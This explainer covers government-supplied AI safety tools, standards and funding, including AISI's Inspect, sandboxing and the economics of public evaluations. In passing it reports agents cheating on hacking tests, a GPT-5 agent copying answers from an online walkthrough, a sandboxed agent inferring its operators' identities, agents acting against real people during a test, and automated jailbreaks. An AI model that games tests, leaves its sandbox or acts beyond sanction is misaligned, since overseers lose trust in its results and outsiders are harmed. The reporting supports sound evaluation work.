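# Government-Supplied Safety Tools, Standards and Funding for AI Developers

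## What does it mean for a government to supply AI safety infrastructure?

Government-supplied AI safety infrastructure is the software, technical standards, funding and expertise that public bodies offer to the people who build and test AI systems. Developers may use, adapt or decline what a government offers. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first public institutes for this work in 2023 and 2024, and other governments followed. The few companies that train the most capable models have far more money and staff than these public bodies, so it is unclear how much public tools can change what the companies do.

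A small example comes from biology. In late 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute, or AISI, in February 2025) and the US AI Safety Institute jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and AISI published accounts of both exercises. The institutes used SeqQA, a set of questions covering 15 common laboratory tasks with DNA sequences. Researchers outside government wrote the questions, and the institutes contributed a way of testing models on them that provided software tools and removed the usual option of declining to answer.

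Meta copied that set-up in 2026 for its own model, Muse Spark. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, it removed the option to abstain, gave the model a Python environment with four libraries for handling DNA, and recorded a score of 97.3 per cent. Meta followed the institutes again for the next version, which scored 98.2 per cent, according to its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*.

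xAI, the maker of the Grok models, borrowed software instead of a procedure. For xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the document it published about that model's risks, the company ran a set of 40 hacking puzzles named Cybench inside Inspect, AISI's free program for running tests. It let Grok 4 execute code, switched off the safeguards that customers meet, and found that the model solved 43 per cent of the puzzles without hints. The program came from the British state, the puzzles from academics, and the model and its settings from xAI. Neither institute had the power to order Meta or xAI to do any of this.

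### Supply, adaptation and practice

In an enabling approach to governance, a public body supplies tools, standards, money or knowledge that developers may use and adapt, instead of mainly issuing orders. When this works, a developer adapts the tool or standard to its own models, systems and procedures, then changes its practice. For example, it might catch a problem it would have missed and add a safeguard or hold back a release.

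Any link can fail while the others hold. What a government supplies may be poor or out of date. In Meta's SeqQA results, four of the five models scored above 93 per cent, so a set-up from 2024 could barely distinguish the leading models of 2026. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in every one of its own evaluations of hacking ability, which makes raw scores hard to trust whoever runs the test.

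Developers may never adapt a tool that a government supplies. In spring 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of tasks that test whether an AI agent has the skills it would need to copy itself from machine to machine. Developers can run it but are not required to. Companies can also adapt a tool so much that their results are no longer comparable. When Meta compared Muse Spark 1.1 with rivals at finding software vulnerabilities, it warned that the comparison was only approximate because each company had used its own settings and supporting software.

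The hardest thing for outsiders to see is whether practice has changed. After its tests, xAI added narrow filters against help with biological and chemical weapons. It added nothing for hacking beyond its basic policy of refusing harmful requests, because it judged that current models were still much weaker than human professionals at carrying out a whole attack. That may have been a sound reading of the results, but an outsider who knows only that a developer ran a public tool and added no safeguards cannot tell whether the developer was reassured by the results or ignored them.

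*Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, raises a sharper version of this problem. It points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when the public assessment of a model differs from the company's own.

### What governments supply

Evaluation tools are the most visible kind of supply. Besides Inspect and RepliBench, AISI has released dozens of ready-made tests, a library for experiments on controlling untrustworthy AI agents, and SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether an agent can break out of its isolated environment. In June 2026 it published parts of the engineering behind its testing platform as the Engineering Playbook. AISI expects people to adapt the Playbook to their needs. A researcher can adopt a single component, while an organisation starting from nothing can copy the whole design.

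Standards and guidance tell developers how to do something, but developers do the work themselves. In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does much of this work, writing mostly voluntary technical standards. In autumn 2026, NIST and two security agencies issued ten practices for cases in which an AI agent, during training or testing, acts without instruction in ways that undermine its operator's controls. The practices are voluntary, so companies can choose which to follow. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming containment before agents resume work, and notifying the government.

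Money and computing power go mostly to researchers. AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as people intend, announced its first 60 projects in February 2026, when its total funding reached £27 million. An earlier AISI scheme chose 20 recipients for grants of up to £200,000 to work on the safety of AI as society uses it. Britain also has an £11 million fund for new technology in AI assurance, the business of checking other firms' AI systems (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Experiments on large models are expensive, so free computing time saves universities money. The largest developers benefit indirectly, if at all, from the methods that grantees publish.

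Only governments have some of the knowledge that is useful for testing AI models. The AI Security Institute argued in 2024 that state-backed testers can build national security information into their evaluations in a way that others cannot. A rich company can still do a lot in biology without this help. Meta hired consultants with decades of experience in biodefence and, with one of its contractors, wrote its own tests of dangerous steps in making biological weapons. Testing for nuclear capabilities is harder to do alone. xAI did not test Grok 4 for nuclear or radiological capabilities, reasoning that governments restrict the relevant information, so models are unlikely to have learned it. The same restriction would make it hard for a company to write a good nuclear test, or to check xAI's reasoning, without a government's help. A public body can also offer a developer threat intelligence,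 and in return it usually wants pre-deployment access, meaning the chance to test a model before its release.

### Orders, licences, lawsuits and promises

The usual alternatives to government supply either compel companies or let them regulate themselves. A mandate imposes a duty on developers and penalizes them for breaching it. Licensing requires developers to get permission before they train or release a model. Liability leaves that decision to developers but makes them pay for any harm afterwards. Under industry self-regulation, companies write and enforce their own rules. The Commons committee wants Britain to adopt several compulsory measures, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and a power to restrict or halt deployment.

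*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute's October plan for working out good practice with industry, states the enabling position: AISI is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

In practice the categories overlap. RAND, the US research institute, outlined four ways to get AI developers to improve their security. The fourth is self-regulation, but it is also an enabling approach because government helps with standards, intelligence and technical expertise. The White House and several leading companies have released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, in which each company promises internal controls, a team to run them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* treats this as self-regulation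 but adds that a federal agency might punish a company for breaking a public promise.

The important difference between a mandate and a purely enabling approach is that a developer that refuses to comply with a mandate faces a penalty, while one that declines government help loses only that help. This may be a small loss for a company that can build its own tools.

### The vocabulary of testing

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The Commons committee notes that most of the advanced models come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. This is one reason for a country like Britain to offer developers help, since it could not easily compel them to act.

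An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. SeqQA and Cybench test ability. xAI tested Grok 4's behaviour with MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when it has an incentive to lie. Grok 4 did so 43 per cent of the time. xAI found that telling the model to be honest lowers the rate, and the version it reported on already included that instruction.

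Elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's best performance, can decide a test's result. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9 per cent of the Cybench puzzles on a first attempt. When Meta recalculated the score under the tightest limit on how much text the model could produce, it fell to 35.4 per cent, below the older Muse Spark 1.0's 42.5 per cent. A tester with a small budget would have wrongly judged the older model more dangerous. Refusals also distort scores, so Meta ran many of its weapons-related tests on a version of the model with most of its refusal training removed.

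A scaffold is the software that lets a language model use tools and work in steps. The model itself only produces text, so the scaffold passes its commands to a computer, returns the output and prompts the model for the next step. Meta ran its most sensitive weapons tests with no additional tools because it had to keep the confidential questions on isolated machines. It therefore described the results as a lower bound on what the model could do.

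A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to contain a model's actions. Staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran RepliBench in one, using simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible. But sandboxes can leak. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox on its own research platform, and the agent inferred the institute's name, the identity of a human operator and a timeline of some of the institute's research. Later that year, during what AISI described as a routine test of hacking ability, agents took sustained and unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

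Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Most evaluations give every model the same tasks, whereas a red team keeps changing its approach until an attack works. In February 2026, AISI's red team published an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks, prompts that reliably get past a model's safeguards, against the best-defended systems. The team has also attacked the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their own AI agents.

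### The main public suppliers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and says it has over 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart is part of NIST and has changed its name twice. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the first change as a turn away from "safety" under the Trump administration, and ARI's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* dates it to June 2025. The second followed an executive order that told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

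Singapore divides the work between a research institute and a foundation that develops testing tools with industry. In July 2026, the international network of institutes, whose ten members include Kenya and the European Union, announced its first joint guidance on how to run evaluations, as the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports.

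| Body | Founded | Names | Legal powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | 2023 | AI Safety Institute until February 2025, then AI Security Institute | None |
| CAISSI (US, within NIST) | 2024 | US AI Safety Institute until June 2025; then Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); since autumn 2026 Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | None of its own; voluntary agreements |
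| EU AI Office (within the European Commission) | 2024 | Unchanged | Yes, through the Commission |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Grew out of the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre founded in 2022 | None |
| AI Verify Foundation (Singapore) | 2023 | Unchanged | None |
| International network of institutes | 2024 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes; now International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | None |

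A body without legal powers depends on the goodwill of developers and sometimes of other governments. AISI tests new models under voluntary agreements, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount how its access lapsed for 17 days in autumn 2026 after the White House asked the companies to hold their models back until US agencies had finished their own reviews. CAISSI also helps developers test their models. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology as well, so it argues against some of the rules that other governments might impose on those developers.

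The EU AI Office both helps developers comply with rules and enforces them. Developers of general-purpose models must comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, but they can show this by following the voluntary Code of Practice or in some other way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from 2 August 2026 the Commission can request information, demand access to a model or order its recall. By contrast, a company that chooses not to use Inspect doesn't have to explain its decision to AISI.

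## Why would developers build too little of it themselves?

The largest AI companies can afford to write their own safety tests, and Meta, for one, already does. The economic argument for public supply is that companies left to themselves will still spend less on tests and safety methods than they would if they counted the benefits to everyone else. There are several reasons to expect this, but they apply much more strongly to some safety tools than to others.

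### Expensive to write, cheap to copy

A test that can still distinguish the best models is expensive to write, because the writers need both deep knowledge of a field such as medicine or law and a good idea of where AI models go wrong, and few people have both. But once the questions exist, another developer can run them for little more than the price of computing time. Meta, for example, benefited from the British and American institutes' work on SeqQA by copying their set-up.

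Economists call something a public good if one party can use it without leaving less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, apply the idea to tests that have become a common standard. Whoever writes such a test pays for the experts and the checking, while rival developers, regulators and businesses choosing a model all benefit. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, add that evaluators are typically not paid in proportion to what their measurements are worth to others.

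Safety methods also spread to rivals, which economists call a spillover. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects large spillovers in AI safety because the research mostly produces ideas and algorithms, which spread more easily than machinery. Much of it is also basic research in very young fields, so a company must pay up front without knowing whether the work will succeed. Competition makes that cost harder to recover, because each company has fewer sales to spread it over when more rivals share the market. Evidence from other industries is mixed. Trout cites one study in which firms in concentrated industries invested more in controlling pollution, and a later one that contradicts it.

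If every company can use the others' safety work for free, each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay for it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues call this free-riding in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, and they expect it of countries as well as companies.

### An illustration with ten developers

The numbers in this example are invented. Ten developers of equal size can all use the same testing tool. The tool has quality Q, and each unit of quality costs 1 to build, whoever pays for it. Each developer gains ln(Q), the natural logarithm of Q, which rises more and more slowly as Q increases. Raising Q from 1 to 2 is worth 0.69 to a developer, but raising it from 9 to 10 is worth only 0.11, because early improvements fix the worst gaps.

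When the tool's quality is Q, a small improvement is worth 1/Q per unit of added quality to a developer deciding alone whether to pay for it, and it costs 1 per unit. If Q is 0.5, adding 0.01 units is worth 0.02 and costs 0.01, so the developer should pay for it. If Q is 2, the same addition is worth only 0.005, so the developer should not. The developer breaks even at Q = 1. The other nine developers face the same calculation, so none of them will add anything once Q reaches 1. Total quality is 1 whether one developer pays the whole bill or all ten share it.

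If the ten developers decide together, a small improvement is worth 1/Q to each and 10/Q to the group, and still costs 1 per unit. Building more benefits the group until 10/Q falls to 1, at Q = 10. Whole units give the same answer, since going from 9 to 10 is worth 1.05 to the group and costs 1, while going from 10 to 11 is worth only 0.95.

| Quality (Q) | Gain to each developer, ln(Q) | Gain to all ten | Cost | Gain to all ten minus cost |
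|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 10.99 | 3 | 7.99 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 23.03 | 10 | 13.03 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 29.96 | 20 | 9.96 |

Suppose the state supplies 3 units for free. Each developer now has a tool of quality 3, and a small improvement would bring a developer only a third of what it costs, so nobody adds anything. Q rises from 1 to 3 rather than 4 because the developers stop paying for the unit they used to fund, which is called crowding out. The state has supplied less than a third of the best amount, but the group's net gain, counting the state's spending as a cost, has risen from −1 to 7.99, which is nearly two-thirds of the possible improvement.

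The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A developer that gained far more than the others would pay for higher quality. The example also counts only the developers' gains. If the public as a whole gained another 10 × ln(Q) from safer models, the best quality would be 20, but even ten developers who cooperated perfectly would stop at 10.

Esposito and Zhang prove a general version of the same result. In their model, a private producer of tests captures only a fraction of the tests' value to society. It invests until its share of the benefit from a little more spending equals the cost of that spending, so it stops too early. The fraction is one tenth in the example above. Nobody knows what it is for real tests, and Esposito and Zhang list it as an open question.

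### Harm that falls on other people

A company has less reason to prevent an accident if someone else will suffer most of the damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual images that an AI system makes of people without their consent. The victims suffer the psychological and social harm, which doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. A company that delays a release to do more testing may also lose customers to a less careful rival.

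Lawsuits can push some of the cost back onto the developer. But it is hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and the developer shares responsibility with the businesses that build on its model and the people who use it. A court also can't take more from a company than it owns, so in a very large accident, damage beyond that point costs the company nothing extra. Trout reports strong evidence of this effect from studies of environmental damage. Fear of bankruptcy does give owners a reason to be careful, since they would lose future profits as well as the company's current assets. Trout doubts that this helps much with AI start-ups, which are spending investors' money quickly and have more reason to fear falling behind than a rare disaster.

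Harm to outsiders is a less direct reason for public supply than the copying problem. A free test lowers the cost of being careful, but a company that would bear little of the damage may still skip the test or ignore the result.

### Marking one's own work

A developer that tests its own AI has an interest in the score. Esposito and Zhang extend their model to let companies spend effort on influencing a test. The more that depends on the scores, the stronger a company's incentive to tilt the test towards what its own AI does well. A company can do this without changing the marking, by choosing which abilities to test and which failures to leave out. Hiring an outside evaluator doesn't fully solve this, because an evaluator may not want to upset a paying customer, a conflict that Dave and colleagues also note.

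Developers also write the rules for what happens after a bad result. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025), a close reading of OpenAI's safety policy, concludes that the public can't rely on the policy, partly because its section on competition seems to make OpenAI more tolerant of deploying dangerous capabilities. The paper extends this conclusion to self-regulation by AI developers in general, which is a broad claim to base on one company's document. A company may also do better in practice than its policy requires.

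### Safety that pays for itself

Customers dislike unreliable products, so developers have good commercial reasons to fix many safety problems. Trout's example is hallucination, where a model presents invented claims as fact. This makes businesses reluctant to use AI for important work, and the company that solved it would have a large advantage over its rivals. Developers have also extensively refined reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, without a government telling them to. Trout therefore expects the market to deal fairly well with frequent accidents that hurt paying customers. But a company that spends money on preventing a rare catastrophe gets no clear advantage over a rival that doesn't.

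Even for ordinary accidents, the market may sometimes provide too little safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that sells access to an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that run customer chatbots. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency pays for the mistake. Each agency wants lower costs than its competitors, so together they spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The supplier may spend too little, because it gains from safety only through its fees, which it negotiates separately with each agency. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay for a safer model, but they don't pool their money because each bargains with the supplier alone.

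Tsoy's model also has an offsetting effect. Safety work on the underlying model helps every agency at once, so the supplier's return on that work grows with the number of customers. With enough customers, the supplier may do so much that the agencies need to do none themselves. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and, in the main analysis, assumes a single supplier, so the model can't be used to determine how much competing frontier developers would spend on preventing disasters.

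### Methods that companies can keep to themselves

Much of what goes into AI safety is not a public good. As Blomquist and colleagues point out, one company's use of computing power, research money or specialist staff leaves less for others. Research findings are easier to share, but a company can keep them secret or protect them as intellectual property, at least for a while. The findings then resemble what economists call a club good, such as a subscription journal, which many people can read at once but only if they have paid.

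Secrecy weakens the argument that companies will invest too little, since a company that keeps the benefits of its work to itself has more reason to pay for it. But other developers then go without those benefits. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that testing data will become a "proprietary moat" if left to private incentives, and calls on governments to pay for certified datasets and standard testing software. Esposito and Zhang describe companies that each spend heavily on solving the same testing problems without adding to any shared stock of solutions. A public tool might save a lot of this duplicated work even if total spending is already high.

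Test questions don't fit the definition of a public good well, because free use makes them less useful to others. If a developer publishes them, they can end up in the data on which other companies train their models, and high scores then mean less. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the current questions secret and publishing the procedures, including how the organisation chooses its question-writers and checks for leaks. AISI's program Inspect fits the definition much better, because it stays just as useful however many people run it.

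Companies sometimes share safety work for selfish reasons. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of AI scientists, points to research that developers would benefit from sharing widely. One reason might be that an accident at one company damages the reputation of all of them. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, according to Trout, the owners of American nuclear plants realised that they were "hostages of each other" and built an unusually effective system for policing themselves. But it took a serious accident to prompt them, and a federal regulator stood behind the system. American car insurers jointly fund a research institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash, but Trout considers such cooperation between insurers an exception.

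### How much has anyone measured?

The recent papers offer much more theory than measurement. Esposito and Zhang have the most direct data, from micro1, a company that recruits professionals to help train and test AI models. The more than 1,000 people in the data, who work in law, medicine, engineering and finance, earned on average 15 to 25 per cent more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest, after allowing for field, credentials and experience. This is decent evidence that good test questions are expensive to write, but it doesn't show that companies buy too few of them, since rare skills would earn more even in a market that worked perfectly.

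Dave and colleagues built a simulation in which language models played AI companies, regulators and investors over 40 monthly rounds. They used it to compare tests with public questions to tests with secret ones. On most tests, secrecy brought scores closer to what customers experienced, but on a few it widened the gap. They present the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and some of the gap follows from assumptions they built in. The simulation also doesn't compare public with private funding, so it can't show that the market supplies too little testing.

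For catastrophic risks, Trout relies partly on a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. Fewer answered "much more" when the question also gave biased AI decisions as an example of the problem. Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. The survey covers researchers' opinions about priorities, but not what companies spend or what extra spending would achieve.

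### Would a government do better?

Even if developers build too little, a government may not build the right thing. In the example with ten developers, the state supplies 3 units of quality at the price a company would pay, but a real public body has to find people who can do the work. Bengio and colleagues report that some institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity to engage with AI research, and that major laws typically take years while models improve from month to month. If harder questions cost more to write, as Esposito and Zhang argue, a government must also keep paying more after its tests are finished just to keep them useful.

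A government also has to know where the shortage is. In Tsoy's model, if the travel agencies already pay for some safety work, subsidizing them raises the total, while a modest subsidy to the supplier only leads the agencies to cut back. If the agencies spend nothing, the subsidy should go to the supplier. An official who can't see what the companies spend could easily subsidize the wrong one.

Governments have made expensive mistakes in judging risks. Trout notes that the American flood insurance programme has had trouble with its prices and finances, and that the terrorism insurance programme charges essentially flat rates regardless of risk. Because these are insurance schemes, they are weak evidence about whether officials can write good software, but they are more relevant to whether officials can decide which dangers deserve a test.

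Public bodies have their own interests too. Esposito and Zhang want the law to protect publicly funded testing institutes from the companies whose models they test, but a government may also want its national companies to do well. Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling safety a public good could reduce private spending on it, if companies expect to have to give away whatever they pay for.

Trout would instead require frontier developers to buy insurance against catastrophes, ideally from a single insurer that they own together. That insurer would pay for an accident at any of them, so it would have a reason to fund safety research that no single developer would. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although the company did not finance the research. Developers are unlikely to set this up voluntarily, because a company has little reason to insure against damage too large for it to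 ever pay for. Even a compulsory scheme would probably neglect speculative methods with no bearing on its customers' current products, and Trout still regards public grants as essential for exploratory research.

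## How does a government evaluation tool work, and what do developers change?

Inspect is the free program that xAI used to run its hacking puzzles on Grok 4. The UK AI Safety Institute, now AISI, released it in spring 2024 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and pass on the code, even inside a commercial product. According to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform*, Ian Hogarth, then the institute's chair, wanted other organisations to "adapt and build upon" it. In *Case Study*, JJ Allaire (2024), the engineer who led Inspect's development, gave another reason for publishing the code, that outside researchers can then check the government's methods.

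### The parts of a test

A test in Inspect is a short file of Python code that defines a task. Each task has a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a table with one row per question. One column holds the input given to the model, and another holds the target, which is either the right answer or guidance for marking. The solver is the procedure for getting an answer from the model, and it can be a single request or a long session in which the model uses tools. The scorer marks the answer against the target.

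The documentation for AISI's *Inspect* includes an example about computer security. One input is a question about how to store passwords safely, and the target answer is a family of scrambling methods, with two examples. A good answer might use different words from the target, so the scorer uses a language model to compare the two and judge whether the answer is correct. For multiple-choice questions, a simpler scorer compares letters, and Inspect can shuffle the options first.

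The task file doesn't have to name a model. The tester names one in the command that starts the test and supplies an access key from the company that hosts it. Inspect has built-in connections to more than 20 providers and can also run models on the tester's own machines. A tester can put the same questions to Claude instead of GPT by changing the model name in the command.

Tests of agents also need a sandbox, where Inspect runs the commands that the model issues. Inspect logs every test, by default in a folder on the tester's own computer. The tester can use a viewer in the web browser to read what happened on each question.

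### One agent test from start to finish

The documentation works through a capture-the-flag test, a kind of exercise that security students also use. In each challenge, the player has to find the flag, a short string of characters hidden somewhere in a computer system.

The dataset has one row per challenge, with instructions for the model, the files the challenge needs and the correct flag. For each row, Inspect starts a container, an isolated software environment that behaves much like a small separate Linux computer, and copies the files, but not the flag, into it.

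The solver is Inspect's built-in ReAct agent, a scaffold that runs a loop of reasoning, acting and observing. It sends the model a prompt describing the game and offers two tools, one for running Linux commands and one for running Python. Suppose the challenge is a single file scrambled with a simple code. The model first requests a list of the files. Inspect runs that command in the container and returns one file name. The model then opens the file, gets a line of apparently random letters, and writes a few lines of Python to unscramble it. The result has the form of a flag, so the model submits it.

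The scorer passes the answer if the correct flag appears anywhere in it. The model gets up to three attempts, and the test stops after 30 messages, counting those sent both to and from the model. The opening instructions use two messages, so a model that sends one command at a time gets about 14 commands. The log shows whether a failed model was stuck on the code or ran out of messages.

The model runs outside the container. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (August 2025) describes how Inspect also runs outside it and sends in only the commands that the model requests. If an agent deletes everything in its container, the test program and the log survive. AISI acknowledges that a future agent might attack Inspect's own code from inside the sandbox. Inspect's release notes also list a fix for a smaller, more ordinary gap that let an agent's commands bypass the transcript and the checks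 on its output.

### What a developer changes

A developer that wants to run the capture-the-flag test on its own new model can keep the structure and replace almost everything inside it.

| Part of the test | In the public example | What a developer might use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Model connection | A model on a provider's public service | An unreleased model on the company's own servers |
| Prompt and scaffold | A short description of the game and the ReAct loop | The company's own agent product |
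| Tools | Linux commands and Python | Web search or specialist security software |
| Budget | 30 messages and three attempts | Millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write |
| Scoring | The flag appears in the answer | Extra checks for cheating |
| Tasks | Published challenges | Confidential challenges by the company's staff |

Many of these changes need no editing of the test itself. A user can set the model, server address, solver, sandbox and task options when starting a run, according to AISI's *inspect_ai* reference pages. Inspect can also hand the whole challenge to an outside agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. A company that sells such an agent has good reason to test its model this way, because its customers will use the model with that scaffold and not with ReAct.

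Giving an agent more tools can spoil a test. The American centre, then called CAISI, read transcripts of agents attempting the Cybench puzzles and found that some had looked up the answers online, three times for OpenAI's GPT-5 and once for its o3. In one case GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough and submitted the flag it contained. A developer that allows internet access therefore has to read the transcripts as well as the scores. AISI has published a tool for this, Inspect Scout, and in 2026 it added Transect, which helps evaluators follow what an agent did and decide which parts to examine closely.

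The token budget can affect test results as much as the choice of model. *More compute, more capability*, published by AISI in July 2026, compared the same models on small and very large token budgets. About 8 per cent of AISI's hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. AISI also estimated the longest task each model could finish with an 80 per cent chance of success, measured by the time a skilled person would need. For one recent model, this rose from around 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to around four hours with 50 million. On HealthBench, a medical test, tokens beyond the usual budget made no difference. AISI suspects extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

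Large token budgets are expensive. AISI estimates that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on week-long work. When CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 with Inspect's built-in agent, it allowed 1 million tokens per task on two of its tests and 500,000 on a third, by its own weighted count. A frontier developer with its own data centres can afford much more. AISI has tried to reduce the cost with optstop, a free tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough and uses the computing on tests whose results are still uncertain.

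Developers can most easily mislead themselves in scoring. If a task uses a language model to mark answers, Inspect defaults to the model under test. The tester can name a different marker in the starting command, and probably should for anything that affects a release. Some subjects need a new scorer. In a mathematics test, for instance, "2x+3" and "3+2x" are the same answer, but a program that compares text would mark one of them wrong. The documentation shows how to write a scorer that uses a model to judge whether the two are equivalent.

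To add private tasks, a developer mostly just has to write them, because Inspect reads ordinary tables from the developer's own computer. Secret questions often have to stay on machines with no internet connection, as Meta's most sensitive weapons questions did. *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), from Generality Labs, the London nonprofit that maintains the Inspect Evals library of ready-made Inspect tests, explains how to download the data on a connected computer and carry it to an isolated one. Nothing in this process sends a score to AISI, so a company can run a government's test on an unreleased model without the government knowing.

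These changes leave in place the division into dataset, solver and scorer, the log format and the way commands reach the sandbox. An engineer from another organisation can therefore quickly find the questions in the adapted test and see how the marking works, though that doesn't make the two organisations' scores comparable. AISI uses this shared structure in its own buying and commissioning. Its *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, which sets the rules for tests submitted to one of its teams, requires every submission to use Inspect, follow a fixed folder structure and pass a set of automatic checks.

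### Why the program alone was not enough

A single capture-the-flag test can run on a laptop, but testing a frontier model before release involves hundreds of tasks, confidential models and agents that might do damage. Inspect covers only part of that work. In June 2026 AISI said that researchers also need somewhere to run untrusted code, a way to manage and audit their requests to model providers, and computers large enough to host models. It said almost every team that attempted serious testing had built this infrastructure from scratch and rarely wrote down how. The Engineering Playbook was AISI's attempt to publish its own version, in five layers.

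The first layer, Evaluate, is Inspect itself. The Isolate layer covers sandboxes, and AISI supplies three add-ons for it that differ in strength. Docker Compose runs a few containers together and is the easiest to start with. Kubernetes manages large numbers of containers and can start or stop them as demand changes. Proxmox gives an agent a complete virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and AISI recommends it for high-risk tests.

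To choose between them, a team decides which tools the model may use and whether it can run code, how hard it should be for the model to break out into the host computer, and which outside systems it can reach over the network. A plain container with no network connection might be enough for an agent that only has to unscramble a file, but a plain container would be reckless for an agent that is supposed to practise escaping from sandboxes, a task that AISI increasingly sets.

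Connect sits between an organisation's researchers and the companies whose models they use, so that the organisation can audit requests and control costs. Run is the platform researchers work on, including the machine, the data and the means of deploying finished programs. Scale provides the computing needed to host the largest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, also needed this kind of infrastructure and built a platform called Hawk around Inspect. According to METR's *Inspect Hawk*, Inspect supplies the tasks, solvers, scorers and sandboxes, and Hawk runs them in bulk on Amazon's cloud service. A researcher lists tasks, agents and models in one file, and Hawk runs every combination, so twenty tasks with three agents and five models would make 300 runs. Hawk also manages access keys, stores results in a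 searchable database and controls which staff may use which model. This control is important for anyone with confidential access to an unreleased model. Some of this infrastructure keeps running, and presumably costing money, when nobody is testing.

Frontier developers must already have something like the Connect, Run and Scale layers, because they couldn't train or sell models without them. The Playbook is probably much more useful to a university, a small testing firm or a new government institute.

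The Playbook can also go out of date, and AISI calls it a snapshot that it promises to keep updating. In October 2026, after agents in one of its tests acted against real people and organisations, AISI published an account of recent security changes and the work that remained. Anyone who copied its sandbox design in June has reason to check what AISI has changed since.

### Who uses Inspect

Most of the figures on uptake come from the AI Security Institute (AISI). In November 2024 it counted more than 50 code contributors to Inspect, and by June 2026 there were more than 240. The library of ready-made tests grew from "dozens" at its launch in November 2024 to more than 90 in September 2025 and more than 200 by June 2026. These numbers measure contributions to the project, not how many organisations rely on it, and the tests vary a good deal in quality.

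Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has given the fullest account of a decision to switch to Inspect. It had its own testing software, designed for its needs, and had run tens of thousands of test questions through it. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists the drawbacks of switching. Apollo would have less control over design decisions and might wait longer for new features. Moving its existing tests across could take weeks and would introduce new bugs. But Apollo had found it painful to convert tests for partners who used other software, and it thought everyone was wasting effort by solving the same problems separately.

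Apollo ran a three-month trial, hit problems that it judged fixable, and then switched. The quality of the support seems to have mattered a lot. AISI's engineers often answered complicated questions within hours, and several features that Apollo requested were ready the next morning, which is better service than a small organisation could usually expect from a government department.

AISI's later summary of this episode slightly overstates what Apollo wrote. According to AISI, Apollo cited features that would have taken months to build, specifically secure sandboxes and tools for examining a model's internal workings. Apollo actually wrote that it expected Inspect to gain such features. It was counting on future public investment, and it got at least some of what it expected when AISI published its sandboxing toolkit in August 2025 and helped Apollo, METR and CAISI adopt it.

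Other governments' institutes also use Inspect. CAISI ran its DeepSeek V4 tests with Inspect's built-in agent, and an AISI researcher wrote in 2025 that CAISI had based its version of Cybench on the one in the public library. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect. They suggest that it could also become the standard for assurance firms and AI companies if the government supports it for long enough.

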